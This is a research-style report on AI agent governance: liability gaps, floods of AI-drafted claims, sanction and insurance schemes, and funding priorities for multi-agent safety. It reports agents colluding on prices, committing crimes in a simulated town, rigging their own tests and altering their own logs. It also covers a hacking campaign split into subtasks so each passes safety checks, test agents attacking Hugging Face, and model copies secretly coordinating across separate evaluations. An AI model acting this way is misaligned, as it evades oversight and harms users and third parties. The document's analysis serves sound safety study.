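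Negligence law also generally covers only harm the defendant could have foreseen. An AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so a deployer can argue that nobody could have predicted them. A proposal from the research organisation LawAI would have courts use clear categories that favour the injured party when deciding whether anyone owed a duty of care. Courts would examine the facts closely only when deciding whether the defendant broke that duty and caused the harm.

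*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes sorting cases by the role the agent played. An agent that works like an independent contractor would raise questions of product liability, and one that gives bad advice, questions of professional malpractice. Insurance policies might need new terms for harm from an agent that drifts from its instructions.

Kolt (2026) starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Its usual tools are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt doubts that these will work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale.

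US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to LawAI. The bills covered topics as different as deepfakes and biased decision systems, but did not necessarily address legal recourse for harm caused by agents. Scholars were still proposing basic categories for agents in mid-2026, so victims had little way to predict whether they would win a lawsuit. Improving the model doesn't settle these legal questions and may complicate them, since a more inventive agent is more likely to cause harm in a way nobody foresaw.

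### Whether an aligned agent needs stakes

Perhaps it doesn't matter that an agent has no reputation to lose and can't be punished, if it is honest. Most people wouldn't steal from a friend even if nobody could find out, and developers may eventually make agents more consistently honest than people. On this view, threats are a crude substitute for good character. The company behind the agent also has plenty to lose, so outside pressure can change how it uses the agent even if the agent has nothing at stake. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, the company stopped freeway rides in other states too.

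*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a similar case using guns. A mechanism can stop an unauthorised person from firing a gun, but a society's safety from guns depends on the laws, liability, training and norms that govern their owners. Only people and institutions can be held accountable for what a tool does, so calling a model "rogue" misrepresents a failure of human judgement as an act of the machine.

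This argument is persuasive about who should have something at stake, because fining an agent achieves little if no person or company has to pay. But there are three reasons to doubt that alignment and the deployer's existing stakes are enough.

A customer can't verify that a stranger's AI agent is aligned. Suppose an honest trade earns the customer $10 and a dishonest one costs $2,000. The customer should trade only if fewer than about 1 in 200 agents are dishonest. If 1 in 100 are, the 99 honest agents lose the business too, because the customer can't tell them apart. Even perfect alignment would not fully reassure the customer, since an aligned agent does what its own developer and user intend, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that the owners of two agents may want incompatible things. A developer can train its model to be honest with everyone, but this helps only a customer who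 knows which model is running.

Instructions are also always incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2019 that an objective trained into a model has gaps, just as a contract does. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary, incomplete contracts still work between people because courts and norms fill the gaps. A catering contract may not cover a burst water main that stops the caterer from serving 200 lunches, but both sides know roughly what a court or trade custom would require.

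Greater skill reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A more capable agent can infer a sensible budget for a pair of shoes, because that depends on what its own user would want. But if the caterer and the client disagree about who should pay for the spoiled food, understanding the client's wishes better only makes the client's agent a better advocate, so someone neutral still has to decide.

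The last reason is that deployers don't pay for all the harm their agents do, even when they can afford to. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* notes that providers often limit their liability by contract, and that proving liability can cost more than a case is worth. An agent that overcharges 10,000 people by $30 each does $300,000 of damage, but few of those people will hire a lawyer to recover $30.

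### Procedures that effort used to protect

Some institutions have weak defences against heavy use because using them always took work. In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that widespread AI deployment can degrade institutions by amplifying the scale, speed and opacity of their operations. Großmann explains that anyone could always submit hundreds of public comments, applications or legal filings, but doing so took too much time or money. AI makes it quick and cheap, and the volume can degrade an institution even if every document is harmless.

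A person who cares only about money files a claim when

chance of winning × amount won > cost of filing

A 2% chance of winning $2,000 is worth $40. If preparing the claim takes five hours that the claimant values at $20 each, the claim isn't worth filing. If an agent prepares it for $1, it is worth filing at any chance above 1 in 2,000, but the court's cost of reading it hasn't changed.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for surges of this kind in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. Some German social courts, for example, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

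A rise of that size can overwhelm a court that has little spare capacity. If a court can decide 1,000 cases a month and receives 950, it keeps up. After a 55% increase it receives about 1,470, and within a year it has a backlog of more than five months' work.

The evidence doesn't show how much of each surge AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues collected only cases where somebody had already blamed AI, only 25 of the 84 cases included figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They also judge the strain so far to be moderate. A study of 1,600 US federal court filings by people without lawyers put the share of AI-generated text at 1.0% in 2023 and 18.0% in early 2026. A critique from Georgetown Law faults the study for relying on AI-detection software and ignoring economic causes.

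It also objects to treating these litigants as a burden, since AI may be the only legal help they can afford. Many of the extra claims may be good ones that people couldn't make before. An institution that relied on the effort of making a claim to limit demand was turning away deserving claimants along with frivolous ones.

Better and cheaper agents will probably widen this gap. In 87% of the cases, AI helped people produce sophisticated text with little effort, and they usually handled the rest themselves. Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. An agent that could also find benefits its user had never heard of, fill in the forms and appeal every refusal would remove most of the remaining effort. Some barriers are already failing, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs.

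Governments can restore a barrier quickly by charging a fee, and Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to contain most surges. But a $50 fee would deter both a person with a 2% chance of winning $2,000 and a person with a 50% chance of recovering $80, because each claim is worth $40 on average. Fees are also hardest on the poor. Verifying applicants' identities and limiting how many claims each can file would be fairer but would take longer to set up.

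Institutions can use AI too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies could use it to group public comments by issue, which would have helped with the 700,000 comments on one US air quality rule. Form letters would count as a sign of public concern but not as separate technical evidence. Schmitz and colleagues found that in 21 of their cases, governments had responded to a surge by introducing AI tools, mostly for a single step of the process.

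This works best where the institution only has to read what people send. It is harder where the institution must also check whether the work is true, as in science. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that publication stops being a reliable signal of truth when the effort needed to produce plausible work falls faster than the effort needed to verify it. Törnberg proposes that journals charge for submissions in credits, which the operators of research agents would earn by reviewing other work. The number of papers submitted would then depend on the number of reviews done. Törnberg runs an experimental journal with rules of this kind, and warns that they could encourage superficial reviews.

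A promise to pay for errors can replace some of the information about quality that effort used to give. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that such a promise can still show quality once persuasive expert work costs almost nothing to produce. Suppose clients pay $500 extra for a report whose author promises $10,000 if it is wrong. A careful author who errs 1% of the time expects to pay $100 and makes the promise. A careless author who errs 20% of the time expects to pay $2,000 and does not make it. The judgment-proof problem also undermines this remedy. If the careless author has only $1,000, the expected payment falls to $200 and the promise becomes worth making, so clients learn nothing from it.

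### Experiments with sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes building rules and penalties into the environments where agents interact. A public "governance graph" would define who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The sanctions are meant to make following the rules better for an agent than breaking them.

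A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), tested the idea in a simulated market where agents tended to collude. It used six combinations of models, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Enforced sanctions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A written ban without enforcement produced no reliable improvement.

In the 5,280 simulated episodes reported in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), a written constitution reduced violations to zero, as did a technical guard that tracked where information came from. Without any rules, violations became more common when the experimenters lowered the payoff of the agents' fallback option. So a written rule may be enough when agents gain little by breaking it, but may fail when they stand to gain a lot.

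Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that sanctions can also fail. They re-created a simulated town in which agents talk, work and vote, but can also steal, punch and burn down buildings. All the agents ran a Grok model, because the Grok town had been the most violent in the original simulation. In one study, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender received a sanction if the report was proven. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

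The sanctions probably failed because this agent's instructions encouraged crime. In the market experiment, by contrast, sanctions reduced the profit the agents were pursuing. An agent whose goal doesn't include avoiding sanctions has no reason to respond to them, however capable it is. Sanctions can also create new problems. Offenders retaliated against the agents that had reported them, and *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists cascades of punishment among the ways a society of agents can break down.

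More certain proof may have reduced crime among the other agents. A record in which every action carried a digital signature proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs, but a result at least that good would occur about 19% of the time if the record had no effect. When no rule or penalty used the signatures, they did not change the level of crime.

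Blocking crimes before they happened worked much better. Rules that rejected forbidden actions stopped all 341 attempted crimes across 18 runs. The design nearly guarantees this result, and the method covers only actions that a program can recognise, such as a command to set fire to a building. It can't detect whether a message is misleading.

Whoever enforces the rules can also cheat. When one organisation ran the central system dishonestly, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The victims kept filing reports but never proposed expelling the cheating organisation's agents, though they could have. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same tricks led to no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol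 behind that record, although the team registered its plans in advance and published its data.

In both the market and the town, the sanctions applied to the agents. A company that lost money because of its agent would probably change the agent's instructions or switch it off, but neither experiment tested this. Such intervention by companies is the main way liability could make agents safer, and it would work even on agents that ignore threats.

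### Identification, deposits and insurance

Making a deployer pay requires knowing who it is. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes an attacker in the ecosystem around the OpenClaw agent who faced no economic or identity consequences because the institutions that would impose them didn't exist. A registry that linked each agent to a verified person or company would help, as would limits on how many agents each person or company could register. But the paper also warns that some deployers will try to cheat such systems. A dishonest deployer could register its agents through a company with no assets, which would meet the registry's requirements but leave victims no better off.

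The evidence also has to stay intact. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that people harmed by an agent today depend on human processes for redress, and that a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records. A log the agent cannot edit is therefore better evidence than one it keeps itself, and this matters more as agents get better at breaking into systems.

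Marketplaces could require deposits that are forfeited for misbehaviour. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests borrowing from cryptocurrencies, whose protocols discourage misbehaviour with cryptography and automatic economic penalties. A deposit avoids the judgment-proof problem because the money is collected in advance. To deter a $1,000 gain, the deposit must exceed $10,000 if the chance of detection is 10%, but only $2,000 if the chance is 50%. Better records therefore allow smaller deposits by making detection more likely. Deposits still cover only offences that somebody anticipated and wrote into the rules.

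Insurance can work for deployers that can't afford a large deposit. In the earlier example, an insurer whose premiums only covered its expected losses would charge $5,000 without the human review and $2,000 with it. The deployer would buy the $1,000 review because it saves $3,000 in premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes such premiums as drawing the expected losses forward and spreading them over time.

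However, a deployer with $5,000 would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because it expects to lose only $500 without it, compared with $3,000 for the premium and the review. The insurance therefore has to be compulsory. A deployer whose agent earned less than $3,000 would then shut it down, which is the right outcome because the agent's benefits would not cover the review and the remaining harm.

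The insurer must also be able to check that the review takes place. Otherwise it has to charge everyone the same, and an insured deployer has even less reason to be careful. *Acting with AI* reports that insurers are already launching liability products for AI, but warns that these risk creating this moral hazard unless liability depends on whether the deployer verified the agent's constraints and kept its conduct transparent. Compulsory cover would also expose insurers to the failures they fear most, those that hit many customers at once, because thousands of customers may run the same model.

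### Agents that cross organisations

The available remedies depend on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a three-tier framework. Australia's industry department commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, but the framework does not commit the government to any policy.

In the tier called singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. It can inspect, correct or switch off any of them, so missing stakes matter little. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules. The organisations can require deposits, identification or insurance for entry. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority, and nobody can impose such requirements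 on everyone.

Reid and colleagues find that controls move further out of a deployer's reach at each tier, and they list the lack of standards for identifying agents as one of the gaps. Their framework can help a company identify which risks it can manage alone. But it excludes failures in which a person or organisation breaks the agreed rules, so it doesn't address dishonest deployers, for whom stakes matter most.

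*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reputation, mediation and contracting mechanisms for agents among its research priorities. It adds that existing institutions may not adapt quickly enough to implement them. Until they do, a company can cap the sums its agents may commit in open environments at what it can afford to lose.

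## Choosing research by which risks will persist

A research project on AI agents may take a year or two to produce something companies can use, and developers may release several new models in that time. Before paying for the project, a funder needs some idea of whether the risk it addresses will still exist when the results arrive.

### The flawless-agent test

To check whether a risk is structural, researchers can ask whether it would remain if every agent did what its user asked, made no mistakes and never cheated. If it would, removing it requires changing what people ask agents to do or the rules agents work under. Otherwise, better models could in principle remove it.

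| Risk | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand copies pay the same forged invoice | No | Flawless agents have no errors to share |
| An agent rigs the tests of its own program | No | It would write a working program instead |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high together | Yes | Their owners want high profits |
| Agents overload a shared service | Yes | Each user gains when their agent takes more |
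| Agents flood a court with claims | Yes | The court has to read even the accurate ones |
| People harmed by an agent have no recourse | Partly | Fewer people would need it |

A lack of recourse would matter less if agents were flawless, because they would rarely harm anyone by accident. But a flawless agent would also help a swindler defraud people more effectively. Two honest owners can also disagree, like the caterer and the client over the spoiled lunches, and they would still need someone neutral to decide.

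Whether a risk would persist with a flawless model can depend on what "flawless" means. If it means only perfect judgement, a thousand copies of the model might still all pay a forged invoice that looks exactly like a genuine one.

A risk can also pass the test and still fade as models improve. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which one model learned US driving rules, under which cars move right for emergency vehicles, and another learned Indian rules, under which they move left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither model would have done better by following its own country's rules more carefully.

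Even so, Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. If agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none gains by lying or deviating. Problems may remain where agents have no time to communicate, as on a busy road. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals work against the outcome people want, and greater capability may make these problems worse.

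Researchers using the test therefore also need to ask whether anyone in the group gains from the failure. Both drivers want the emergency vehicle to get through, so they will use any new skill to help it. Sellers, however, gain from high prices, so their agents will use new skill to keep prices high.

A risk that would disappear if agents were flawless can still matter for years, because real agents are far from flawless. Suppose agents make 1 million serious errors a year and society could tolerate 1,000. If each year's models halve the error rate and use stays constant, errors reach that level in ten years. If use also grows by 50% a year, total errors fall by only a quarter each year, and it takes about 24 years. Großmann adds that a single failure could affect many systems if agents can replicate themselves, and that competition may favour agents that perform well at the expense of alignment.

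### Evidence from trends

Funders should consider trends across models, because some failures that looked structural shrank within a model generation. For example, when agents had incompatible instructions, older models usually kept fighting or locked one another out, while Mythos 5 agents almost always agreed to a truce. A funder who had seen only the older models could have concluded that such agents were bound to fight, and might have paid for two years of research on a problem that mostly disappeared before the funding ended.

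A trend also reflects causes that nobody thought to include in an argument. We can see that truces became common even if we don't know why, but we need to know why before we predict that the trend will continue. If Anthropic trained its models to settle conflicts, truces may become rarer when it changes that training.

The trend in one failure as models improve is also weak evidence about the trend in another where the agents have different incentives. For example, the fight over programming languages hurt every agent, but the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game profited from matching prices.

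Most group risks don't yet have a trend to extrapolate. With each major model, developers publish a system card that lists the tests they ran. As of August 2026, according to Anderson, the only tests of several agents together in these cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic ones in Anthropic's card for Opus 5. A funder can't conclude from this lack of tests that collusion or overuse of shared resources is getting better or worse.

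### Evidence from structure

Großmann argues for structural reasoning because alignment does not carry over from the parts to the whole. Suppose a developer shows that its model is aligned and concludes that it is safe to deploy. That follows only if the model stays aligned when it interacts with other aligned models. If somebody has to test the group separately, then testing the single model did not show that the group was safe. The same problem arises when the group interacts with people and institutions, so alignment has to be shown again at each level.

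Großmann uses a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues to illustrate how reasonable decisions can add up to a bad result. A program sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra police record more crime there, so the program sends still more. This can run out of control even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Großmann also cites a study by De Marzo and colleagues, who counted an agent as aligned if it followed its default opinion and found that conformity could push a whole population towards the opposite one.

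Safety measures that work for single agents can also fail for groups. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent accepts it.

These arguments show that safe members don't guarantee a safe group, but not that the group will usually be unsafe or that improving the members is a poor way to improve it. Großmann acknowledges that none of the cited studies of group behaviour shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Some of the groups may have failed because of faults in individual agents that a better model would lack. In the study by Shen and colleagues, for example, most of the ethical gap between teams and single agents closed on two of three kinds of task when a newer model replaced the old one.

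Structural reasoning can identify a danger before anyone has data on it. In February 2025, when few companies ran groups of advanced agents, Hammond and colleagues wrote that such groups could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual". In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude to divide a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. Each subtask could pass a safety check that the whole campaign would have failed. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Anderson also reports that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across tests at the UK AI Security Institute that should have been separate.

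This record is impressive but hard to score. Hammond and colleagues listed three kinds of failure and seven risk factors, which they broke down into more than 30 specific problems. With a list that long, some of the warnings were likely to come true. A fair score would also count the problems that have not appeared. Hammond and colleagues themselves say judging how likely and severe these risks are will require new methods.

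The incidents also only partly support the claim that well-behaved agents form badly behaved groups. Human attackers divided up the work in the GTG-1002 case, and most agents on the message board in the Hugging Face case had probably been looking for ways to cheat before they met.

The effect of a plausible mechanism can also be slow to appear or too weak to matter. Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help and recruit others. But the agents at Hugging Face pursued only the modest goal of passing their exercises. Anderson calls the evidence from that incident mixed and expects the tendency to strengthen as models improve.

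A funder can combine the two kinds of reasoning by working out what each implies about the next few models. If collusion is structural, agents should keep prices well above cost even as they get better at settling other conflicts. Running the same pricing game on every major release would test this within a year or two and cost far less than a programme to prevent collusion.

### A priority calculation

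How long a risk will last can matter more than how much harm it does now. Suppose a temporary risk costs 50 a year for two years, and a lasting one costs 10 a year for twenty. The units could be millions of dollars. A funder can pay for research that would halve either of them after one year. The saving is

share of harm removed × annual harm × (T − t)

where T is the number of years until the risk would end without the research and t is the number of years until the research takes effect.

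| Situation | Annual harm | T | t | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary risk | 50 | 2 | 1 | 25 |
| Lasting risk | 10 | 20 | 1 | 95 |
| Lasting risk that AI researchers solve after three years | 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| The same, but adopting the solution takes five more years | 10 | 8 | 1 | 35 |
| Temporary risk, with research that takes two years | 50 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The lasting risk is the better choice at first, although it does only a fifth as much harm each year. If AI researchers would solve it after three years anyway, the other risk becomes the better choice. The funder doesn't need to know exactly when they would solve it, because the lasting risk is the better choice whenever it would otherwise continue for more than six years.

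The funder also doesn't need to be sure. If the lasting risk has a probability p of ending after three years and otherwise continues for twenty, the expected saving is

10p + 95(1 − p)

which exceeds 25 as long as p is below about 82%. A funder who thought AI researchers would probably solve the problem in three years, but gave this only a 70% chance, should still choose the lasting risk.

Research timing matters most for temporary risks. A one-year delay reduces the saving from 95 to 90 for the lasting risk, but from 25 to nothing for the temporary one. Research on temporary risks therefore makes sense mainly when somebody can use the results quickly.

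A temporary risk can do permanent harm. If agents leak a million medical records, a better model next year won't make them private again. Suppose the temporary risk also carries a 5% chance, in its second year, of an irreversible loss of 3,000. Halving that chance reduces the expected loss by another 75, for a total reduction of 100, which puts the temporary risk slightly ahead. A funder should therefore consider the worst harm a temporary fault could do, as well as how often it occurs.

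### Forecasts of automated research

It is uncertain when AI could take over safety research. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives a deliberately naive estimate of about 2031 for automating alignment research. The estimate assumes that an agent could replace alignment researchers once it could do tasks that take a person 130 years of work, which is the AI Futures Model's estimated threshold for replacing the programmers on a leading AI project. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

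Safety research done now is more than marginal if later researchers, human or AI, depend on it. For example, an AI system that sets out to reduce collusion in 2028 could use several years of records of how agents set prices in real markets, but even a very intelligent system couldn't recover those records if nobody keeps them now. Some people infer that most safety research will happen at "crunch time", when AI can do it, and that current work is therefore marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* grants that this view has some logic but suggests that it may reflect a lack of ideas.

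AI will automate some research earlier than other research. According to *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, AI would speed up an agenda much earlier if researchers could split it into tasks of a couple of hours than if its smallest tasks took days or weeks. Simulated markets suit early automation because an AI researcher can run many versions and score each one, which it can't do when studying why a court took two years to accept a new kind of evidence.

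A solution also has to be adopted. An automated researcher might design a good registry of agents in an afternoon, but marketplaces would have to require it and lawmakers might have to pass a statute. In the table, a five-year delay in adoption raised the saving from 10 to 35, enough to put the lasting risk ahead again. Forecasts of automated research therefore weaken the case for working now on technical problems more than the case for working now on institutions.

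Older arguments about timing mostly favour an early start. *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which concerns existential risks, argues that, other things being equal, we should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because more people will probably work on the later ones and each additional worker tends to achieve less than the one before. Automated researchers would strengthen this argument by greatly enlarging the later workforce. An article from the Global Priorities Project gives reasons for both early and late work, but recommends starting early on choosing research directions and helping the field grow.

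### Faults that companies will fix anyway

Developers have commercial reasons to fix the faults their customers notice. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's files will lose that customer, so T may be short even if no funder intervenes. But customers have little reason to complain about a risk they can't see, such as hundreds of other firms relying on the same model, or one that benefits them, such as a seller's agent keeping prices high.

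Hammond and colleagues note that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, in which everyone would benefit from a remedy but each party would rather let others pay for it. They therefore expect private companies to spend too little on remedies such as tools for reporting incidents and monitoring agents. They make an exception for tools that also make agents more useful, such as protocols that let agents communicate, because companies can earn money from these.

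Funders can therefore use the flawless-agent test to choose research. If a risk would persist even among flawless agents, a developer can't remove it just by making its model more skilled. Work on that risk is therefore more likely to be separable from capability, as Ren and colleagues say safety research should be.

### Problems that decision-makers overlook

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving an obvious problem can even be harmful. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment while a problem they can recognise, which Dai calls legible, remains unsolved. They may still allow it when the remaining problems are illegible, meaning obscure or in a common blind spot. Solving a legible problem can therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to solve the illegible ones.

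Dai concludes that, for existential risks, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value. In Dai's view, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

Something similar could happen with ordinary agents. Suppose firms won't let agents make payments until the agents stop exceeding their budgets. If researchers fix this, a thousand firms might deploy the same model a year earlier, and the same forged invoice can then reach all of them a year earlier. But early deployment also brings a year of benefits, and firms can recover from most frauds. The argument is much stronger for a catastrophe that nobody recovers from.

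One of Dai's readers questioned the "halt assumption", the belief that leaders will hold back while they can see unsolved problems. The reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Prompt injection also supports the objection, since companies deploy agents despite knowing that attackers can redirect them. If leaders deploy anyway, solving a legible problem makes deployment safer without speeding it up.

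The objection also weakens Dai's alternative, because leaders who ignore the problems they can already see won't necessarily respond when researchers show them another. Making a problem visible may still help if people with different incentives see it. For example, an insurer that learned how many of its customers ran the same model could raise their premiums, even if the developer did nothing.

The same reader suggested that legible problems may be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would divert scarce researchers to obscure puzzles. Many of the philosophical problems on Dai's list could perhaps wait until people have built a very capable AI that accepts correction. The reader conceded that someone would then have to decide who may correct it, and how. Dai anticipates a different reply, attributed to Paul Christiano, that researchers sometimes must solve a legible problem, such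 as aligning current models, before making progress on a less legible one.

Another reader distrusted any argument that good work is bad because of how other people will respond to it. Dai answered that the usual case against advancing AI capabilities has much the same form. One commenter also pointed out that legibility is a matter of degree, and that working on a partly understood problem may be the best way to get others to recognize it.

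A commenter on Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, argues that alignment work inside AI companies will almost by definition address legible problems. If so, an independent funder adds more by funding work that companies would not think to do, whether or not the companies' own work speeds up deployment.

### Why coordination research cannot replace alignment research

If groups of agents need separate attention, a funder might hope that solving coordination would also solve alignment. The argument is that an AI system will have to learn how to make thousands of helpers trustworthy before it can rely on them.

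*Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that AI agents can coordinate without solving two central problems of alignment: how to shape what a new mind ends up wanting and how to oversee a mind more capable than one's own. An agent that delegates to copies of itself faces neither problem, because it is at least as capable as the copies and can supervise them with ordinary controls. Independent agents can cooperate as people with conflicting goals do, through reputation, deposits and auditable records, without a deep theory of one another's values.

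The exception is an AI system that trains a successor more capable than itself, which puts it in the position people are in now. But agents can gain nearly all the benefits of coordination without building such a successor. Even a system that did build one would need to solve alignment only if it had lasting goals of its own and wanted its successor to share them. A system that simply follows instructions might build a successor without caring what goals the successor had. The essay considers such systems at least as likely as ones that try to preserve their goals, but calls this view highly contestable.

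Research on agent marketplaces and research on alignment may still overlap a little, since tools for verifying what another agent has done could be useful in both. But a funder who expects highly capable successors soon can't count a grant for agent marketplaces as a contribution to aligning those successors. Nor can the funder count an alignment grant as work on marketplaces, because two agents that are perfectly aligned with their owners may still overcharge everyone else.

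### What experts and funders have favoured

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated, from 1 to 5, whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. On the same scale, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings importance and tractability, and multiplied them to get a score out of 25.

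| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 7 | Measuring and evaluating groups of agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| 11 | Safety and emergent behaviour in groups of agents | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |

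All the multi-agent areas ranked in the top 30, even though the survey closed more than a year before the Hugging Face incident. But the exact ranks mean little, because only six or seven people rated each of the three multi-agent areas in the table, and only three or four rated the area in first place. If one person had scored the evaluation of groups one point lower for importance, it would have fallen from seventh to tenth. Respondents also rated only fields they knew, and may have favoured their own.

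The survey measured two of the things a funder needs to know, but not how long each risk would last or whether companies would fix it anyway. A problem could score highly even if the next model would solve it. The survey also left out governance, so a funder can't use its rankings to judge the value of work on liability or compulsory insurance.

Some of the least tractable areas may be good choices for larger funders. Access control, which includes limits on what an agent can reach, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, based on four ratings. Respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much, which is a reason to spend more or wait for a bigger budget. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a later exercise with more than 20 experts, ranks importance and cost-effectiveness separately, which makes such cases easier to spot.

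Funders have begun to support research on multi-agent safety. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org, offered up to $10 million for technical research. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities for the funding: realistic test environments, the science of how groups of agents behave, infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment, and methods of oversight. The funders expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

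Grants run up to $300,000 or $1 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, so the $10 million would cover ten of the largest. The call divides that sum among four broad areas, while O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to imagine spending the same amount on one. The amount per area isn't unusually small, though. O'Brien and colleagues mention a plan by the funder Open Philanthropy to spend $40 million on 21 areas of safety research, which is slightly less per area.

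Google DeepMind's involvement shows that a developer will sometimes help pay for research that benefits its competitors. Within the call, the work on identity and reputation comes closest to the problem of missing stakes, which better models won't solve. A secure identity system protects nobody unless marketplaces require it, so funders could improve the odds of adoption by favouring applicants who already have a marketplace willing to try the result.
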